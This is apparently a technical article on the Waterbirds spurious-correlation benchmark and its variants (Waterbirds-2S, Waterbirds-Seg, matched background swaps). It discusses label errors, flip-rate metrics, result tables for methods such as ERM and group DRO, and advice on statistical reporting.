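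(The corrected release by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues fixes the labels and the extra birds but keeps the original groups, and Citybirds changes only the scenes.)

### One bird on two backgrounds

Suppose a network would classify ten waterbirds like this:

| Birds | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| 6 clear photos | Right | Right |
| 2 less clear photos | Right | Wrong |
| 2 badly blurred photos | Wrong | Wrong |

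If researchers test all ten birds on both backgrounds, accuracy is 80% on water and 60% on land. Changing the background changes the prediction for two of the ten birds, or 20%.

Each bird appears only once in Waterbirds, so a network's accuracy on each background depends partly on which birds were placed there. Suppose ten waterbirds are split evenly between water and land, and a network misclassifies two blurred birds on either background and one clear bird on land. If both blurred birds are on land, the network's accuracy is 100% on water and 40% on land, a gap of 60 points. If both are on water, the same network's accuracy is 60% on water and 80% on land, and it seems to do better when the background is misleading.

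With 642 birds per group, most of this luck averages out. If a model's accuracy is 80% on one group and 60% on the other, the gap has a standard error of 2.5 points. Showing all 1,284 test waterbirds on both backgrounds would reduce it to 1.1 points, assuming that every prediction that changes with the background changes in the same direction, as in the example.

A larger test set doesn't help to compare landbirds on water with waterbirds on land, because the two groups always contain different kinds of bird. A lower score on one group may mean that the background has more influence there, or just that those birds are harder to recognize.

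The share of flips can also reveal more than the difference in accuracy. If $b$ of $n$ birds are right only on water and $c$ only on land, then

$$\text{share of flips}=\frac{b+c}{n},\qquad \text{difference in accuracy}=\frac{b-c}{n}.$$

If 90 of 1,000 predictions change from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right, 15% flip, but accuracy changes by only 3 points. Counting flips also doesn't require labels, so wrong test labels can't distort the count.

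Some predictions are so uncertain that any new scene would flip them. A good test therefore also swaps one lake for another, or one forest for another. If 15% of predictions flip between land and water but 4% flip between two scenes of the same kind, the kind of background accounts for roughly 11 percentage points.

### Waterbirds-2S

With Alavi's corrected species list, 21.1% of the images show waterbirds. In the training data, the background matches the label 95% of the time, and the watermark matches it 90% of the time. The watermark is a semi-transparent "© PHOTOSTOCK" at a random position.

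The test is difficult partly by design. In a trial run with a fainter watermark, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 80.6%. Alavi made the watermark more visible until the network clearly relied on it, and worst-group accuracy fell to 67.3%.

The test set has four versions of each of its 5,794 birds: one where the background and watermark both match the label, one where only the background conflicts with it, one where only the watermark does, and one where both do. Any difference between the columns below therefore comes from these cues, not the choice of birds.

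| Method | Neither misleads | Background misleads | Watermark misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.6 | 91.7 | 97.3 | 65.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 97.7 | 96.7 | 86.6 | 82.2 |
| Group DRO | 98.6 | 93.4 | 96.6 | 85.4 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 96.7 | 95.0 | 93.7 | 89.7 |
| Both cues randomized in training | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 98.3 |

All figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs with a pretrained ResNet-50.

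ERM's accuracy falls by 7.9 points when the background is misleading, 2.3 when the watermark is, and 33.7 when both are. The bird usually provides enough evidence to outweigh one misleading cue, especially when the other cue supports the right answer.

Just Train Twice almost removes the effect of the background, but it increases the accuracy lost to a misleading watermark from 2.3 to 11.1 points. Tests on the original Waterbirds would detect only the improvement. When Alavi randomized only the background in training, accuracy with a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, even though worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% (averaged over five runs).

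The columns combine landbirds and waterbirds, which can hide a weakness in the smaller class. ERM misclassifies 8.3% of the birds when only the background is misleading. If all of those birds were waterbirds, its accuracy on waterbirds on land would be only about 61%. Splitting each column by type of bird would solve this and keep the matched design.

To measure how wrong labels affect training, Alavi also replaced the bird in 5% of the training images with one of the other class and kept the old label. When only the background was randomized, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Wrong labels make the bird a less reliable predictor of the label, so the network relies more on the watermark. Part of this drop may come from the training method, which also penalizes the network for changing its answer between the original image and the edited one. The "tern" errors could be less harmful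 than the errors Alavi introduced, because a network can learn them.

Larger networks also rely on these cues. ERM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 54.7% for a small ResNet-18 to 85.4% for the image network of CLIP ViT-L/14. Training with both cues randomized gave at least 97.1% for all six networks tested.

Without any training on the dataset, the same CLIP model scored 83.5% with prompts that mention species, 74.3% with the plain class names, and 34.5% with prompts about habitat. Prompts about habitat practically direct the model to the background, so a zero-shot score means little without the exact prompt wording.

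### Waterbirds-Seg

In Waterbirds-Seg, a network must label every pixel as background, landbird or waterbird, with CUB's masks as the right answers. Achara and colleagues made two training sets of almost the same size, one with the usual 95% match and one with no correlation:

| Group | Training, 95% match | Training, no correlation | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 1,167 | 615 | 74 | 642 |
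| Landbirds on water | 62 | 615 | 74 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on land | 62 | 615 | 74 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,167 | 615 | 74 | 642 |

With classes of equal size, each background predicts the label 95% of the time, compared with 98.4% for land and 85.2% for water in the original. A plain average over the test images also gives every group the same weight. However, the training set is about half the size of the original and has a third as many landbirds on water. The validation groups are small too, so an accuracy of 90% measured on one of them would have a standard error of 3.5 points.

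The comparison between the two training sets is useful because only the correlation changes. Achara and colleagues divided the pixels that belong to a bird into those with the right class, those with the wrong bird class, and those the network missed by calling them background. These are the errors, in percent of all bird pixels:

| Network and training | Wrong bird, no correlation | Wrong bird, 95% match | Missed, no correlation | Missed, 95% match |
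|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ERM | 5.7 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| ResNet-50, group DRO | 5.4 | 11.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| MiT-B2, ERM | 6.1 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| MiT-B2, group DRO | 4.5 | 11.5 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

(MiT-B2 is a transformer. In both cases the network named here is the part that processes the image, and further layers draw the outline.)

The correlation mainly makes networks misclassify the type of bird, while they still locate the bird almost as well as before. Sometimes a network labels one part of a bird as landbird and another as waterbird. The figures cover all four groups, so the effect is probably larger in the two groups where the background doesn't match the bird. If the extra errors of the ResNet-50 with ERM all fell in those two groups, they would amount to about 14% of the bird pixels there.

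Group DRO gave little or no improvement over ERM, with slightly fewer wrong-bird pixels on the ResNet-50 and slightly more on MiT-B2. The results don't include the spread across training runs, so differences of about a point between methods could be chance. The rise in wrong-bird pixels caused by the correlation is more convincing, because it appeared with both networks and all four training methods, including one that mixed up the backgrounds.

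The "tern" labels are still wrong. The version with the 95% match uses 2,661 waterbirds, but CUB has only 2,483 under the correct species list, so about 90 of the 1,284 test "waterbirds" are landbirds. If these take up as many pixels as other birds, a network that recognized every bird perfectly would still have 3.5% of its bird pixels marked as the wrong class. The lowest published figure without the correlation is 3.6%, so wrong labels could account for much of the apparent confusion in that setting, but they can't explain the rise to 10% or more.

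The low share of missed pixels may be misleading as well. The network has to predict the same mask that was used to cut out the bird, so it can find the outline by detecting the seam where the bird was pasted onto the background. Achara and colleagues repeated the experiment on real photos of cats and dogs, where the networks missed between 7% and 15% of the animal's pixels. There were fewer training images of cats and dogs, so the seam is only one possible reason for the difference.

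The seam matters for another of their tests, in which they filled the bird with a flat color. Networks trained with the 95% match still located the bird well, which the researchers attribute to the background. But the flat patch still has the bird's outline, so this test doesn't isolate the background.

In a more informative test, the researchers filled in the background instead of the bird. Networks trained with the 95% match between bird and background still misclassified the bird more often than those trained without a correlation. The correlation therefore also harms how the network recognizes the bird itself, and removing the background at test time doesn't undo this.

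### Matched background swaps

Wang and Lu kept each bird's pixels, size, position and edge, and replaced only the scene behind it. A bird on land got a water scene from the same part of the dataset, and a bird on water got a land scene. Both twins have the same pose and the same rim of original background, so neither can explain a change in the network's output by itself. (The rim may still stand out more against one scene than the other.)

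The researchers used these pairs to find out where in a network the background has its effect. They ran both images through the network, then ran the original again with one change. At a chosen layer $l$, they replaced the values at the background's positions with those from the twin. If $z(x)$ is the score of the class predicted for the original image, $z(x')$ the score of that class for the twin, and $z_l$ its score after the replacement, then

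$$W_l=\frac{z(x)-z_l}{z(x)-z(x')}$$

is the share of the background's effect that the replacement reproduces. Suppose the score is 6 for the original and 2 for the twin. If a replacement at an early layer lowers it to 2.4, then $W_l=0.9$. If a replacement at a late layer only lowers it to 5.4, then $W_l=0.15$.

On Waterbirds, $W_l$ fell to 0.2 or less and stayed there for at least three consecutive tested layers in 90.8% of the pairs for a ResNet-50 and 93.1% for a vision transformer. This typically began about 60% of the way through the network. By then, information about the background has spread to the positions that show the bird, so changing the positions that show the background no longer removes it. A heat map of a late layer that highlights the bird is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the background.

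These percentages don't show how often networks rely on the background, because Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which the swap lowered the predicted class's score by at least 0.5. That excluded birds for which the background made little difference. To estimate how often networks rely on it, a researcher would have to count flips over all pairs.

They also used the pairs to train a correction that changes the background's positions at a layer chosen for each image. Its worst-group accuracy, averaged over the two networks, was 93.8%, compared with 75.8% for ERM and 91.0% for group DRO. Unlike group DRO, the correction needs a mask of the bird at test time. The training, validation and test sets are the same sizes as in the released dataset, so the labels are probably the released ones. Some of the last few points of accuracy may therefore come from learning the wrong labels.

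Wang and Lu call the twin "cue-removed", but the swap reverses the background's influence instead of removing it. A duck moved from a lake to a forest loses a helpful cue and gains a misleading one. If the two kinds of background have equal and opposite effects, the swap changes the score by twice the effect of either one.

### What a careful user would do now

Anyone comparing a method with older published scores still needs the released images. For new results, the best choice is a newly built version that matches species names by whole words, makes the background the only misleading cue, and shows every test bird on both kinds of background. Waterbirds-2S is better for research on several shortcuts at once, and Waterbirds-Seg will be better for segmentation once someone corrects its labels.

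With CUB's official test photos, the rebuilt dataset would have about 1,194 waterbirds and 4,600 landbirds on each background. A 90% accuracy for waterbirds on land would have a 95% interval of ±1.7 points, compared with ±2.4 if each bird appeared only once. A paper should give the number of images in every group for training, validation and testing. It should also report the accuracy for each of the four groups, the type of average used, and the share of predictions that flip when the background is swapped, with swaps between scenes of the same kind as a control.

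Three training runs are too few for methods whose results vary a lot between runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 3.4 points, as Idrissi and colleagues found for group DRO, the mean of three runs has a standard error of 2.0 points from this variation alone, and reducing it to 1.0 takes 12 runs. That many runs is practical, because a typical ResNet-50 run on Waterbirds-2S took Alavi 2.3 minutes on one A100 processor. Some of the runs should also use a new random draw of the training backgrounds, to vary which birds are in the smallest group.

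Wang and Lu describe a suitable interval for comparing two methods. They randomly draw training runs and then test images, both with replacement, and compute the difference between the methods on the same draws. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Both versions of a bird should stay together in each draw, since they aren't independent.

With only three runs, this procedure underestimates the part of the standard error that comes from training by about 18%, which is another reason to use more runs. It also works better for the difference in one named group, such as waterbirds on land, than for worst-group accuracy, because resampling adds noise that further lowers the minimum across groups.

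A paper should also state which species it counts as waterbirds and whether they include the eastern towhee, western meadowlark and western wood-pewee. If the labels were corrected, it should say whether this was done in the training, validation and test sets or only in some of them. Publishing the prediction for every test image, along with the bird's CUB file name, would let others recompute the scores under a different species list without retraining the model.
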